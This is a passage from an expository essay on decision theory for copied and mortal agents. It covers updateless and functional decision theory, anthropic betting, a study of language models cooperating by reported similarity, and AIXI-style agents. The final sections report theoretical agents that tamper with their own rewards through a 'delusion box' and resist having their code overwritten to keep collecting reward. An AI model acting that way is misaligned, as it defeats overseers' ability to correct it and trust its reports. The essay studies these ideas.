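The alternative is to assign utilities to outcomes for the whole world, such as "both copies get vaccine A". Button C then comes out best in an ordinary calculation, as in the table. But the outcome is the same whichever copy the agent is, so the probability of being the original no longer affects the calculation. One commenter restated the game as two players in separate rooms who each win $100 if they press different numbers, and asked what was so interesting about it. Dai replied that this solution did not use the probability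 of being in either room, so it was unclear what such a probability meant.

The second approach saves the independence axiom for preferences between whole worlds. The remaining lottery is about which vaccine works, and only one of its branches comes true. In 2024, a reader compared the game to a known puzzle about a mother who has one car to give away. She doesn't mind whether her son or her daughter gets it, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. This seems to violate independence until the fairness of the toss is included in the outcome. Button C is even easier to reconcile with independence, because it never gives both copies the same vaccine and so isn't a mixture of what A and B produce.

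Dai agreed, at least for an evidential reasoner, who expects the other copy to press the same button. He thought a causal reasoner would see button C only as an even chance of getting A or B, and would violate independence by preferring C to both. He now suspected that the vaccine game was more of a problem for causal decision theory than for the independence axiom.

That seems too harsh on causal decision theory, because a causal reasoner can also score whole worlds. If it expects the other copy to press C, pressing C guarantees protection. Pressing A guarantees protection only if the reasoner is the original. If it is the clone, both copies get vaccine A and the chance of protection is 1/2. With an even chance of being either copy, pressing A therefore has a value of 3/4, so C is better. The probability of being the original matters here because the reasoner evaluates its own act while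 holding the other copy's act fixed.

Dai thought his argument might still hold where locations interact physically. A commenter illustrated the issue with an agent that enters a room twice, forgetting the first visit, and presses X or Y each time. X pays $100 with probability p on every visit. Y pays $150 with probability p, but can pay only once. Pressing X twice pays $200p on average, and pressing Y twice pays $150(2p − p²), so Y is better only when p is below 2/3, although independence might seem to favor Y for every p because $150 is better than $100. If p = 0.9, X pays $180 on average and Y pays $148.50.

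The axiom holds here too, because Y's chance of paying $150 is p(1 − p/2) per visit, not p. Half of the visits are second visits, and by then the prize is gone with probability p. However, an agent cannot value each location separately and then take a weighted average.

### When "me" changes its meaning

Scoring whole worlds works well in the vaccine game because both copies want the same thing. The copies of a selfish agent do not. Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) describes three ways to design such an agent:

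- It can score its own perceptions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes the reward it observes, works this way.
- It can score the world by a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of the agent, put there when the agent was made.
- It can score the world by a utility function that changes. The agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

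Dai argued that only the second design is reflectively consistent. Under the third, for example, a program cares equally about two future copies until one sees a red wall and the other a green one. Each copy then cares only about copies that saw the same color it did, which is not what the program wanted before it split. Dai's simplest case against the first design has one copy choose, after the copying, between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. A selfish agent that expects to be copied wants that copy to choose the 2 units, but a selfish copy will take the 1.

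The conflict is sharper if both copies have a choice. Suppose each can press a button that gives it 1 and costs the other 2. The payoffs to one copy are:

| | Other copy presses | Other copy does not press |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −1 | 1 |
| Do not press | −2 | 0 |

Before copying itself, the agent cares about both successors and wants neither to press. Afterwards, each copy gains 1 by pressing, whatever the other does, so if the copies reason causally, both press and end up with −1. The agent therefore has reason to rewrite its goals before copying, so that its copies will care about each other. If it values the average payoff, it would accept any loss smaller than 1 per copy to do so.

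Evidential reasoning prevents this result but does not remove the conflict. An evidential copy expects the other to do as it does, so it does not press, because each gets 0 if neither presses and −1 if both do. But if only one copy has a button, the other cannot press in turn, so the first gains 1 by pressing and the other loses 2. Losses can be far larger in bigger groups. In the discussion of *On the Anthropic Trilemma*, Armstrong asked whether a copy would take $1 if doing so cost each of the others $1,000. If ten copies all did so, each would gain $1 and lose $9,000.

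The selfish agent rewrites its code to keep what it values, so the rewrite is consistent with the argument that agents preserve their goals, though it may look like an exception. The words "maximize my payoff" cover both successors before the copying but only one of them afterwards. Everitt and colleagues' theorem about realistic agents does not apply, because it assumes a utility function that gives each history the same score whichever agent evaluates it.

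The timing of the agreement also matters. Once the copies exist, two copies that each have a button would still accept a binding agreement not to press, since each would get 0 instead of −1. But if only one copy has a button, it has no selfish reason to accept.

The second design avoids these reversals, but Dai thought it could not describe people, because we are not born with detailed descriptions of ourselves in our brains. A commenter replied that a brain only needs a way to point to itself, much as a memory address refers to whatever a particular computer stores there. This is a plausible account of human selfishness, but it brings the problem back, because an address copied to another computer refers to that computer's data.

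Dai also doubted that a person should do what a self-modifying AI would do. An agent of the third kind would freeze its current values. A person might instead decide that the changes to their values had been a mistake and return to earlier ones. Returning to the values they had before their first observation would leave them not selfish at all. Dai did not know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep a decision method they would otherwise want to replace.

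### More than one way to be selfish

Armstrong (2011) developed a theory for betting when the number of people is uncertain, in which the agents' attitudes toward each other affect what they should do. In the case Armstrong took up, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails. Each person can buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails. Someone who cares about everyone's total winnings should pay up to $2/3, because two tickets pay off on tails and only one loses on heads, while someone who cares about the average should pay up to $1/2. A forum post called *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014) discussed how a selfish person should bet in such problems.

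Armstrong's answer in 2014 was that "selfish" does not determine a price. Call the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger, and suppose that heads creates one of them at random. If Jack is indifferent to worlds without him, a ticket at price x is worth

(1/4)(0) + (1/4)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − (3/4)x,

so he should pay up to $2/3. But Jack and Roger are exactly alike. Jack could also hold that an exact copy of him is as good as himself, and that it makes no difference which of the two the heads world contains. The ticket is then worth (1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x), and he should pay up to $1/2.

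Armstrong regarded both as legitimate kinds of selfishness. The ordinary idea of selfishness covers only worlds in which each person has a single line of future selves, and it can be extended to other worlds in more than one way. He likewise treated theories of personal identity as rules about whom to care about. A person who thinks that division is death has unusual preferences, but those preferences can still form a consistent utility function.

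One reader objected that a concept can have a best extension even if everyday cases don't reveal it. For example, two people who have seen only sparrows, crows and pigeons may disagree about whether a penguin is a bird, and one of them may be right. Another reader described a selfish agent that averages over everyone it might be. It would pay $1/2 before learning its name and $2/3 afterwards, whether it turned out to be Jack or Roger. Armstrong replied that this rule was not a utility function over worlds, because it treats a missing Jack differently depending on what the agent knows.

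Armstrong thought some selfish goals were worse than others. He called an agent inferior if it follows causal decision theory and values its own future versions but not its fellow copies, because before being copied it would want the copies to cooperate, as the button example shows. An agent that values all its copies equally avoids this problem, but so does a person who cares nothing about themselves at any other moment. That person would soon die, but would not have failed by their own standard. Reflective consistency therefore rules out some kinds of selfishness but doesn't determine which of the others to adopt.

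Dai was still dissatisfied in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023). UDT is updateless decision theory, Dai's own proposal. An agent that follows it chooses one policy for all its copies without first updating on what it observes. UDT avoids the conflict by allowing only goals about the world as a whole, but people seem to have goals about themselves, and Dai did not know how to translate those into goals about the world. He also accepted that disputes about anthropic probability might be disputes about preferences, but this would turn them into ethical questions, which he noted people do not have a great record of solving.

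Vanessa Kosoy, whose theory of learning also offers an answer to the trilemma, replied that it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, so failing to do so is irrational. Kosoy compared the conflict to hyperbolic discounting, in which a person plans to wait for a larger reward but takes a smaller one when it is close. In both cases, different selves disagree and ought to negotiate. Dai did not follow the theory in detail and still considered most of the problems open. Kosoy's argument is convincing for an agent that has not yet been copied, but less so for a selfish copy that never made the commitment and has the only button, because that copy would gain nothing by negotiating.

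Another commenter suggested that an agent unsure whether it is the original or a copy should follow the original's interests. In the button example, this works as long as neither knows which it is. Assuming both do the same thing, the original gets −1 if they press and 0 if they don't, so neither presses. But once they find out, the original gains 1 by pressing, while the copy refrains for the original's sake and ends up with −2. The rule also can't be applied when there is no clear original, for example if the computer deletes the old program and starts two new ones with equal claims to be the original.

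## Choosing one policy for every copy, from 2009

Selfish copies can cooperate as long as none of them knows which one it is, but their interests diverge once they learn this. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent avoids this by choosing the policy that is best from its starting viewpoint, before any copy has learned anything. Every copy then carries out its part of that policy, whatever it has learned since.

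Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) from the point of view of a program with source code S. The program receives an input X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs S in one or more places. If S returns Y on input X, it does so everywhere the world runs it on X, and any program logically equivalent to S does the same. S should therefore return the output that leads to the best outcome for the world as a whole.

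The agent may not know which program its world is. It gives each possible world a weight at the start and never revises those weights, which is why the theory is called "updateless". The agent uses its input only to work out which places in the world its present choice controls.

Dai's main example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*. An agent starts with $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads.

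| Policy | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

An agent that hears the request knows that the coin landed heads, so paying seems to lose $100 for nothing. The reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal and evidential agents both refuse, although both would have seen the value of agreeing beforehand. They therefore have a reason to rewrite themselves before the toss. An updateless agent still gives tails a weight of 1/2, so it pays without needing to rewrite itself.

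Dai's first version chose an output for one input at a time, which can fail when copies with different inputs need to coordinate. Suppose two copies learn that they are number 1 and number 2, and both win a prize if they press different buttons. The best button for each depends on what the other presses. Dai's revised version chooses for all inputs at once. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the procedure:

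1. List every mapping f from inputs to outputs. Each mapping is a policy.
2. Compute the expected utility of each one, EU(f) = Σ M(f,E) · U(E). Here E is a complete way the world could run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f,E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f.
3. Find the mapping f* with the highest expected utility.
4. When an input X arrives, return f*(X).

None of these steps uses the probability of being number 1. A copy needs its number only to look up what to do. If several policies are equally good, the copies still agree, because they run the same program and so break the tie the same way. For the absent-minded driver, the procedure selects a 2/3 chance of continuing at every exit. It also avoids stable policies that are worse than the best one.

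An updateless policy can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an agent predicts the color of each ball drawn from an urn of five red and five white balls. The best policy gives red a probability of 1/2 at first and 4/9 after one red ball, as an agent that revised its beliefs would.

The two approaches disagree in a problem from *SUDT* (2014), Benja Fallenstein's simplified version of the theory. Someone makes a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin that has a 1/1000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, all the copies wake in green rooms. If it lands tails, one wakes in a green room and the rest wake in red ones. The copies in green rooms choose H or T, and humanity survives only if their choice matches the coin.

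A thirder who wakes in a green room puts the odds of heads at about 1,000 to 1, since a million times as many copies wake in green rooms after heads as after tails. If the thirder also reasons that the other copies will choose as it does, it picks H, and humanity survives with probability 1/1000. The best policy is T, which saves humanity with probability 999/1000. The thirder has counted the extra copies twice, once in the odds and once in the effects of the choice.

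UDT has had more followers on forums than in universities, but there are related theories in academic work. In the Oxford thesis *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a causal theory that evaluates whole policies. An agent following this theory also declines to condition on some observations, which Barnett considers a virtue in an agent that needs to give reliable assurances.

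Dai left two large gaps. The agent needs a way to judge what would follow mathematically from each of its possible outputs, and Dai simply assumed an unspecified "mathematical intuition" for this. The agent also needs preferences about programs that match its preferences about the physical world. Dai's proposal also raises the question of whose starting viewpoint should count. In the comments, Dai considered an AI that responds to each input with whatever its creator would have entered for it in a giant lookup table, so the creator's viewpoint is the one that counts.

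### A ticket that pays on tails

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) uses how the copies value one another, rather than the probability of being a particular copy, to derive the odds at which they should bet.

Take again the coin that creates one copy on heads and two on tails, with a ticket at price x that pays 1 on tails. Since the copies are identical, either all of them buy or none does. Under total weighting, buying is worth

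(1/2)(−x) + (1/2) · 2(1 − x) = 1 − (3/2)x,

which is positive for any price below 2/3. Under average weighting, the two tickets on tails count as one, so buying is worth

(1/2)(−x) + (1/2)(1 − x) = 1/2 − x,

which is positive for any price below 1/2.

These are also the prices that a thirder and a halfer would pay if each considered only their own ticket, because they assign probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2 to tails. But the calculations above use only the coin's odds, so the difference in price comes only from whether the agent adds or averages.

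Armstrong needs up to three principles to get from these sums to what a copy should do:

- An agent can commit its later selves to an act, if they remember the commitment and share its preferences.
- The way a problem came about makes no difference to the right choice. This covers copies that had no earlier self to make a commitment.
- If two problems offer the same possible joint choices, with the same utilities for each agent, the agents should choose the same way in both.

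Selfish copies need the third principle, because they want different things and an earlier self can't commit them. The price then depends on how they are selfish, as it did for Jack and Roger. Copies that count whoever exists on heads as themselves have the same utilities as under average weighting, so they make the same choices. For copies that care only about their own body, buying has half the expected utility it has under total weighting. Halving the utility doesn't change whether buying is worthwhile, so these copies choose as they would under total weighting.

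| What each copy values | Highest price |
|---|---|
| Some outside cause, such as making paperclips | 2/3 |
| The copies' total winnings | 2/3 |
| The copies' average winnings | 1/2 |
| Itself, counting whoever exists on heads as itself | 1/2 |
| Itself, counting only its own body | 2/3 |

A causal decision theorist can reject the third principle, because it lets a copy take credit for choices it does not cause. Armstrong answers that selfish agents would want everyone to follow the principle, so it amounts to a deal between them. This defense is weaker than those for the other principles, because a selfish agent may want others to keep the deal while breaking it itself.

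Armstrong's theory also reinterprets an old difficulty for halfers, whose probabilities depend on the "reference class", the set of observers they count themselves among. In his theory, the corresponding choice is whom to include in the average. If the agent also averages over n outsiders who exist either way, the highest price it will pay is (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n). This price is 1/2 with no outsiders, 4/7 with one and about 0.65 with ten, and it approaches 2/3 as n grows.

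We can infer a copy's probabilities from its bets only if we already know how it values the other copies. This undermines attempts to settle the dispute between thirders and halfers by betting, but it doesn't prove that either side's belief is false.

Armstrong applies the theory to Nick Bostrom's "presumptuous philosopher" thought experiment, in which two physical theories are equally likely. On one, the universe contains a trillion observers, and on the other, a trillion trillion trillion. The smaller universe has one such philosopher and the larger has a trillion trillion. A philosopher who reasons like a thirder bets on the larger universe at a trillion trillion to one, whatever the experiments show. Armstrong thinks this is reasonable for someone who cares about everyone's total winnings, because in the larger universe a trillion trillion philosophers win the same bet. He argues that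 a selfish philosopher should bet at even odds.

But that answer fits only one kind of selfishness. A philosopher who cares only about his own body is far more likely to exist in the larger universe, so by the reasoning of the ticket example, he should accept the same long odds as the altruist.

According to the doomsday argument, humanity will probably die out soon, because we are more likely to find ourselves this early in history if few people come after us. Armstrong turns this into a choice between two tickets, one that pays if humanity survives and one that pays if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. Suppose each has a probability of 1/2 and survival makes the total population ten times larger. An agent that averages winnings over everyone values a payment one-tenth as much if humanity survives, so the ticket on the unrelated event is worth 5.5 times as much to it. It therefore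 bets as if it expected doom, even though it gives survival a probability of 1/2. An agent that adds up everyone's winnings values the two tickets equally.

### Policies that decide whether one exists

An updateless agent does not revise the weights it gives to possible worlds, even when it observes that it exists, so it still considers worlds that do not contain it when it chooses. A reader of *SUDT* objected that people may not care about worlds they are not in. Fallenstein replied that the utility function can represent this by giving every outcome in those worlds the same number. In most problems, that number does not affect the choice. But if the agent's choice determines whether it exists, the number becomes the value of not existing and can change what the agent chooses.

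*You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), a forum post, gives an early example. Two boxes hold $100 each, and you may take both or only the second. You then learn that the god Prometheus made you from a blueprint, and that he used only blueprints of people he expected to take one box. His predictions were good but not perfect. You already exist, and taking one box costs you $100, but a policy of taking both would probably have kept you from being created. One reader said they would take a million dollars over horrible self-mutilation, even if Prometheus had created only people he expected to choose the mutilation.

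The best-known case of this kind is an objection to functional decision theory (FDT), a close relative of UDT. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function it uses to decide, wherever anything computes that function. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper for a journal, describes the case in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. A person is deciding whether to have a child, and having one is certain to make the person's life miserable. There is reason to believe that the person's father faced the same choice and followed FDT. The person would rather live miserably than never have existed.

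To compare the theories, suppose that a happy life is worth 10, a miserable life 4 and never existing 0, and that there is a 0.9 probability that the father did what FDT recommends.

| Theory | Have a child | Stay childless | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | 10 | Stay childless |
| Evidential | 4 | 10 | Stay childless |
| Functional | 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | Have a child |

A causal reasoner can't affect what the father did. An evidential reasoner's choice isn't evidence about it either, because the reasoner exists and so can already be certain what the father did. A reader of *You're in Newcomb's Box* calculated this for a similar case, in which someone exists only if their parents chose to have them. Only the functional reasoner sets this knowledge aside and asks how likely the person would have been to exist under each recommendation.

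FDT's recommendation depends heavily on the value assigned to never existing. If that value is n instead of 0, having a child scores 3.6 + 0.1n and staying childless scores 1 + 0.9n, so FDT recommends having a child only when n is below 3.25. A person who sets n at 3.5 still prefers a miserable life to never existing, but under FDT should stay childless.

It is also unclear who could hold the starting viewpoint here. An agent facing counterfactual mugging existed before the coin toss and would have wanted to be the kind that pays, but before the father's choice there was nobody who could have wanted to be the kind of person who has a child.

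Schwarz objects that people who follow FDT in this situation have much worse lives than people who follow causal decision theory. The forum writer Heighn replies in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* that the comparison is unfair, because the functional reasoner's father shares her theory and the causal reasoner's father does not. In Heighn's revised case, every father shares his child's theory. Functional reasoners then have children and live miserably, while most causal reasoners never exist. With the numbers above, a functional family line averages 3.6 and a causal one averages 1.

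Heighn also considers giving both people a causal father, and claims that the functional daughter would then live happily while the causal daughter would never be born. This can't be right, because a causal father would decide against having a child in both cases. The revised case is the stronger reply.

The dispute is about whether to count only the people who actually face the choice. Among them, those who stay childless always do better. If one compares whole policies and includes the people who never come to exist, a policy of having children can do better. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* sides with Schwarz, arguing that if someone rigs the world against rational people, being rational will sometimes leave them worse off. A defender of FDT can accept that claim and still disagree about who is rational.

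A commenter on Schwarz's post argued that the case is impossible. If every ancestor used the same theory and existed only because the previous one had a child, someone must have been first, and that person had no such reason to accept a miserable life. Schwarz replied that the case is possible because the father's theory makes his choice likely but not certain.

Schwarz also objects on more technical grounds. An agent following FDT considers what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from the one it has. This is like asking what would happen if 7 were even, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a false assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how to compute probabilities under such an assumption. The missing method closely resembles Dai's "mathematical intuition". In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill notes that many people in the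 rationality community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

Real cases would need a creator that predicts how its creation will reason. *You're in Newcomb's Box* suggests that evolution is such a creator and that people who take one box should therefore have as many children as possible, though it invites readers to refute the idea. Readers answered that evolution doesn't model anyone's reasoning and that a person's choice now can't undo their ancestors' success. A programmer who predicts how a system will behave before deciding to build it is more like Prometheus. In the comments, the post's author suggested that the argument might be a way to make an AI want to do what its creators intended.

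### A chooser that ends after choosing

A predictor can also create a chooser just to see what it does. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that this is the only conceivable way to predict people almost perfectly in Newcomb's problem. The predictor scans the participant and runs a detailed simulation of their thoughts. If the simulated person takes one box, the predictor puts a million dollars in the real closed box. The simulation presumably ends soon after the choice. Neal assumes that the simulated person is conscious and can't tell that they are in a simulation.

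A participant who is thinking the problem over therefore doesn't know whether they are the real person or the simulated one. Taking one box instead of two costs the real participant $1,000 if the chooser is real, and gains the real participant $1,000,000 if the chooser is the simulation. Neal gives each possibility a probability of 1/2. For a causal reasoner who wants the real participant to do well, the gain from taking one box is

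(1/2)(−$1,000) + (1/2)($1,000,000) = $499,500.

For an evidential reasoner, the gain is $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. This is about twice as much when R is close to 1, because the evidential reasoner also expects the other chooser to take one box. An updateless agent calculates a similar gain without asking whether it is itself real. With perfect prediction, a policy of taking one box yields $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both yields $1,000, a difference of $999,000.

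Neal's causal argument depends on the simulation caring about someone who will outlive it. If it doesn't, its choice makes no difference to anything it values, so a causal reasoner should choose as if it were real and take both boxes. An evidential reasoner would still take only one. Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre and probably incoherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cares only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble them, should not care about their own future either.

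That goes too far, because the real participant will never remember the simulation's thoughts or carry out its intentions, whereas a person's future self normally does both. Someone can therefore consistently care about their later self and not about a twin. But taking one box is still the better choice for a causal reasoner as long as the simulation values a dollar for the real participant more than a thousandth as much as the real participant does.

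Neal adds that a participant may do best by choosing at random if the predictor runs several imperfect simulations and follows the majority. With three simulations that each randomize independently, taking both boxes once in 6,000 times earns about eight cents more on average than always taking one. With a very large number of simulations, a participant could take both boxes almost half the time and gain nearly $500 on average, because most simulations would still almost always take one box.

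All of this applies only when the predictor runs a simulation. If a less accurate predictor relies on statistics about people like the participant, Neal recommends taking both boxes. He similarly thinks that a player in the prisoner's dilemma who cares only about their own payoff should defect.

### Choosers that are alike without being copies

Armstrong extends his theory to agents that resemble one another without being copies, as language models often do. He uses what he calls a "self-confirming linking". A linking restricts which combinations of choices two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if believing it makes both agents act in a way that fits it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the belief that both players will choose alike is self-confirming, because two players who hold it both cooperate. Believing that they will choose differently makes both defect, so that belief is false. An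 agent that follows Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same.

Small differences between agents can limit the linking between their decisions. Suppose each copy in the ticket example has a 50% chance of liking the ticket's color, and values the ticket 0.05 more if it does. The copies can still count on choosing alike at prices below 2/3 or above about 0.72. Between those prices, believing that they will choose alike could lead them to choose differently. Armstrong leaves open how agents that differ should divide the gains from cooperating when several divisions are possible.

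In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models treat similarity as a reason to cooperate. They had nine models play a single prisoner's dilemma and told each model how similar the other player was to it, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They collected ten answers from each model at each level. When they did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

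| Model | Cooperation as reported similarity rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rises from never to always, becoming complete somewhere between 60 and 80 percent similarity |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaks at 70 percent at a similarity of 80 percent, then falls to zero |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Never cooperates |
| GPT-4o | Mixes both choices at every level, with cooperation rising slowly |

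In their written reasoning, the models regularly cited their own payoff and seldom the players' joint welfare, which suggests that most of them were not being generous. As the reported similarity rose, up to 96 percent of the answers included the argument that players who think alike will reach the same decision. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker even at 100 percent similarity, as a causal reasoner would.

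Kundu and colleagues also offer a model of this reasoning. Let b be the probability that the other player will make the same change if you change your strategy. If b is 0, the players choose independently, and if b is 1, they are exact copies. Suppose both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 3. A player who switches from cooperating to defecting then expects

b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b,

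which is less than 2 whenever b is above 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable at any similarity above that level, provided that the reported score really measures b.

The models paid little attention to whether it did. In a further test, the researchers told five models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized the score as noise, and even they cooperated about 25 and 67 percent of the time, respectively, when it was 100 percent. Cooperating isn't necessarily a mistake when two such models play each other, since a shared belief in a meaningless score can be self-confirming. But against GPT 5.4 mini, a model that trusted the score would cooperate alone and get the worst payoff.

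Scores based on the models' real answers to test questions also varied with the choice of test. With scores from questions about morality or personality, models playing each other recovered about 72 percent of the possible gain from cooperating. They almost always defected when the scores came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which their answers often differed. The models and the game were the same in both cases, so the score strongly affected the models' choices but did not reliably measure how alike those choices would be.

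Even two runs of the same model may choose differently. At a reported similarity of 80 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven answers out of ten. If that is its true rate, two independent runs would make the same choice only 58 percent of the time. They would still share a policy in Armstrong's sense, which allows identical copies to choose at random as long as they use the same odds, but one run's choice would be a poor guide to the other's.

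## Agents that can cease to exist, from 2011

The simulated participant in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem ceases to exist soon after choosing, whatever it chooses. In 2011, researchers began to study agents whose choices affect how long they exist. A theory of choice for these agents has to assign a value to not existing.

Most of this work builds on AIXI, an idealized learner that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives a percept, made up of an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI revises these weights as percepts arrive and takes the action with the highest expected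 total reward. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same starting weights. AIXI still does not get the highest reward in every environment.

In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove by contradiction that no computer can run AIXI. If a computer could run it, some computable environment could simulate it too, and could give a reward of 0 as long as the agent did what AIXI would do and a reward of 1 at every step once it did anything else. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own policy there, even though departing from it would bring reward. AIXI is also "dualistic", in Demski and Garrabrant's term, because it exists outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can damage the process by which it chooses.

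### When the environment can overwrite the agent

Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring weakened this separation in two steps. Their 2011 paper, *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, lets the environment read the agent's code and introduces an offer called the Simpleton Gambit. According to LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit*, the agent can get a larger reward than it could earn any other way, but only by turning itself into a program that always takes the same default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts, but if it has misjudged the offer, it gets very little and can no longer do anything about it.

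Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, then let the environment overwrite the code as well. The code is part of the environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. They also gave the agent a "delusion box", which can alter the agent's input before the agent receives it. The box stands for any shortcut of this type, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers rewards. They compared four agents:

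| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its input | Sets its reward to the maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations showing that it has reached its goal, the sooner the better | Fakes those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next input correctly | Makes its input predictable |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many possible environments as it can | Avoids using it all the time |

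The reward-seeker may use the box without being sure that it exists. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to the box existing and expects an average reward of 0.5 without it. Using the box is worth at least p, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.5p + (1 − p), so the agent will use the box if p is above 2/3.

In an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau explained that the knowledge-seeker differs because an agent cannot learn anything by faking its input, since it already knows what it put there. The 2011 version was designed for environments without randomness, so it could mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever. Orseau said that a newer version, developed with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, did not have this problem.

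An agent with a delusion box loses nothing by using it unless something can destroy the agent. To study this danger, Ring and Orseau added a survival agent, which gets 1 at each step if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argued that a reward-seeker that knows its environment acts exactly like the survival agent if the environment can replace the reward-seeker only with a simpleton, which always acts the same way and sets the box to output zero. The reward-seeker can use the box to get 1 at every step while its code is intact, but it gets 0 at every step after the replacement. Its total reward is therefore the number of steps for which it keeps its code, which the survival agent also maximizes.

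This argument covers a special case, and Ring and Orseau only think it reasonable to expect the same of a reward-seeker that has to learn about its environment. The argument also depends on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton left the box set to output 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing when the environment overwrote its code, so it would have no reason to resist. The reward-seeker cares about its code only because Ring and Orseau assumed that the rewards stop when the code is gone. Agents that preserve their goals similarly protect their code for the sake of what it will achieve.

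The other agents are harder to predict. A goal-seeker might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and then use the box, or it might pursue its real goal instead. The prediction-seeker has to replace its observations with predictable ones, so it can't see danger coming, but watching for danger would cause prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but only so that it can keep learning, because an intact agent that learns nothing new gets no utility.

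Even the pure survival agent may never find out that an action has become safe or useful. If it suspects that the action makes the environment delete its code for one step, it may never try that action again.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be best suited to artificial general intelligence, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. This is a modest standard, since an agent that wants only to learn has no reason to care how its experiments affect others.

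### Missing probability as a chance of death

After an agent is overwritten, a program still runs and collects rewards. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, considered an agent that stops interacting with its environment altogether. They argued that AIXI's mathematics already includes this possibility.

AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and some programs stop producing output at some point. No general method can identify all of them in advance, so AIXI has to include them. As a result, its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. It might give 0.6 to seeing a light and 0.3 to seeing darkness, with the remaining 0.1 on programs that produce nothing. Mathematicians call such a defective distribution a "semimeasure". The shortfall after history h and action a is

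L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a), summed over all percepts e.

Martin and colleagues interpret L as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying at that step. A policy chooses an action in response to a history that ends with a percept, so if no percept comes, the agent can't act again.

The value of an action then follows from the usual formula. With r(e) for the reward in percept e and a constant discount factor γ,

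V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) · [r(e) + γ · V(h, a, e)],

where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing after that percept. If the action is certain to kill the agent, every P(e | h, a) is 0, so V(h, a) is 0. If the shortfall is 0.1, the surviving 0.9 counts as usual and the 0.1 adds nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent acts as if the missing probability led to a state that it can never leave and that always pays 0. Nobody has to decide that death is worth 0, because the sum simply has no term for it.

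An older formula for AIXI penalizes death even more heavily. It counts rewards only in histories that never end, so an early death also cancels the rewards the agent received before it. *On the Computability of AIXI* gives the example of an agent that chooses between a reward of 1, after which the environment ends, and a tiny reward, after which the environment continues forever with no further reward. Under the older formula, the agent takes the tiny reward. Martin and colleagues use the newer formula, which counts the rewards the agent received while alive.

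### Why adding a constant changes the choice

Death always has a value of 0, so whether the agent seeks or avoids it depends on the range of the rewards. Martin and colleagues prove this for an agent that knows its environment and has at least one action whose value is not 0. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no action has a negative value and at least one has a positive value, so the agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it. If all rewards are negative, every action that might let it live has a negative value, so the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever it has one. Subtracting 1 from rewards that lie between 0 and 1 therefore makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

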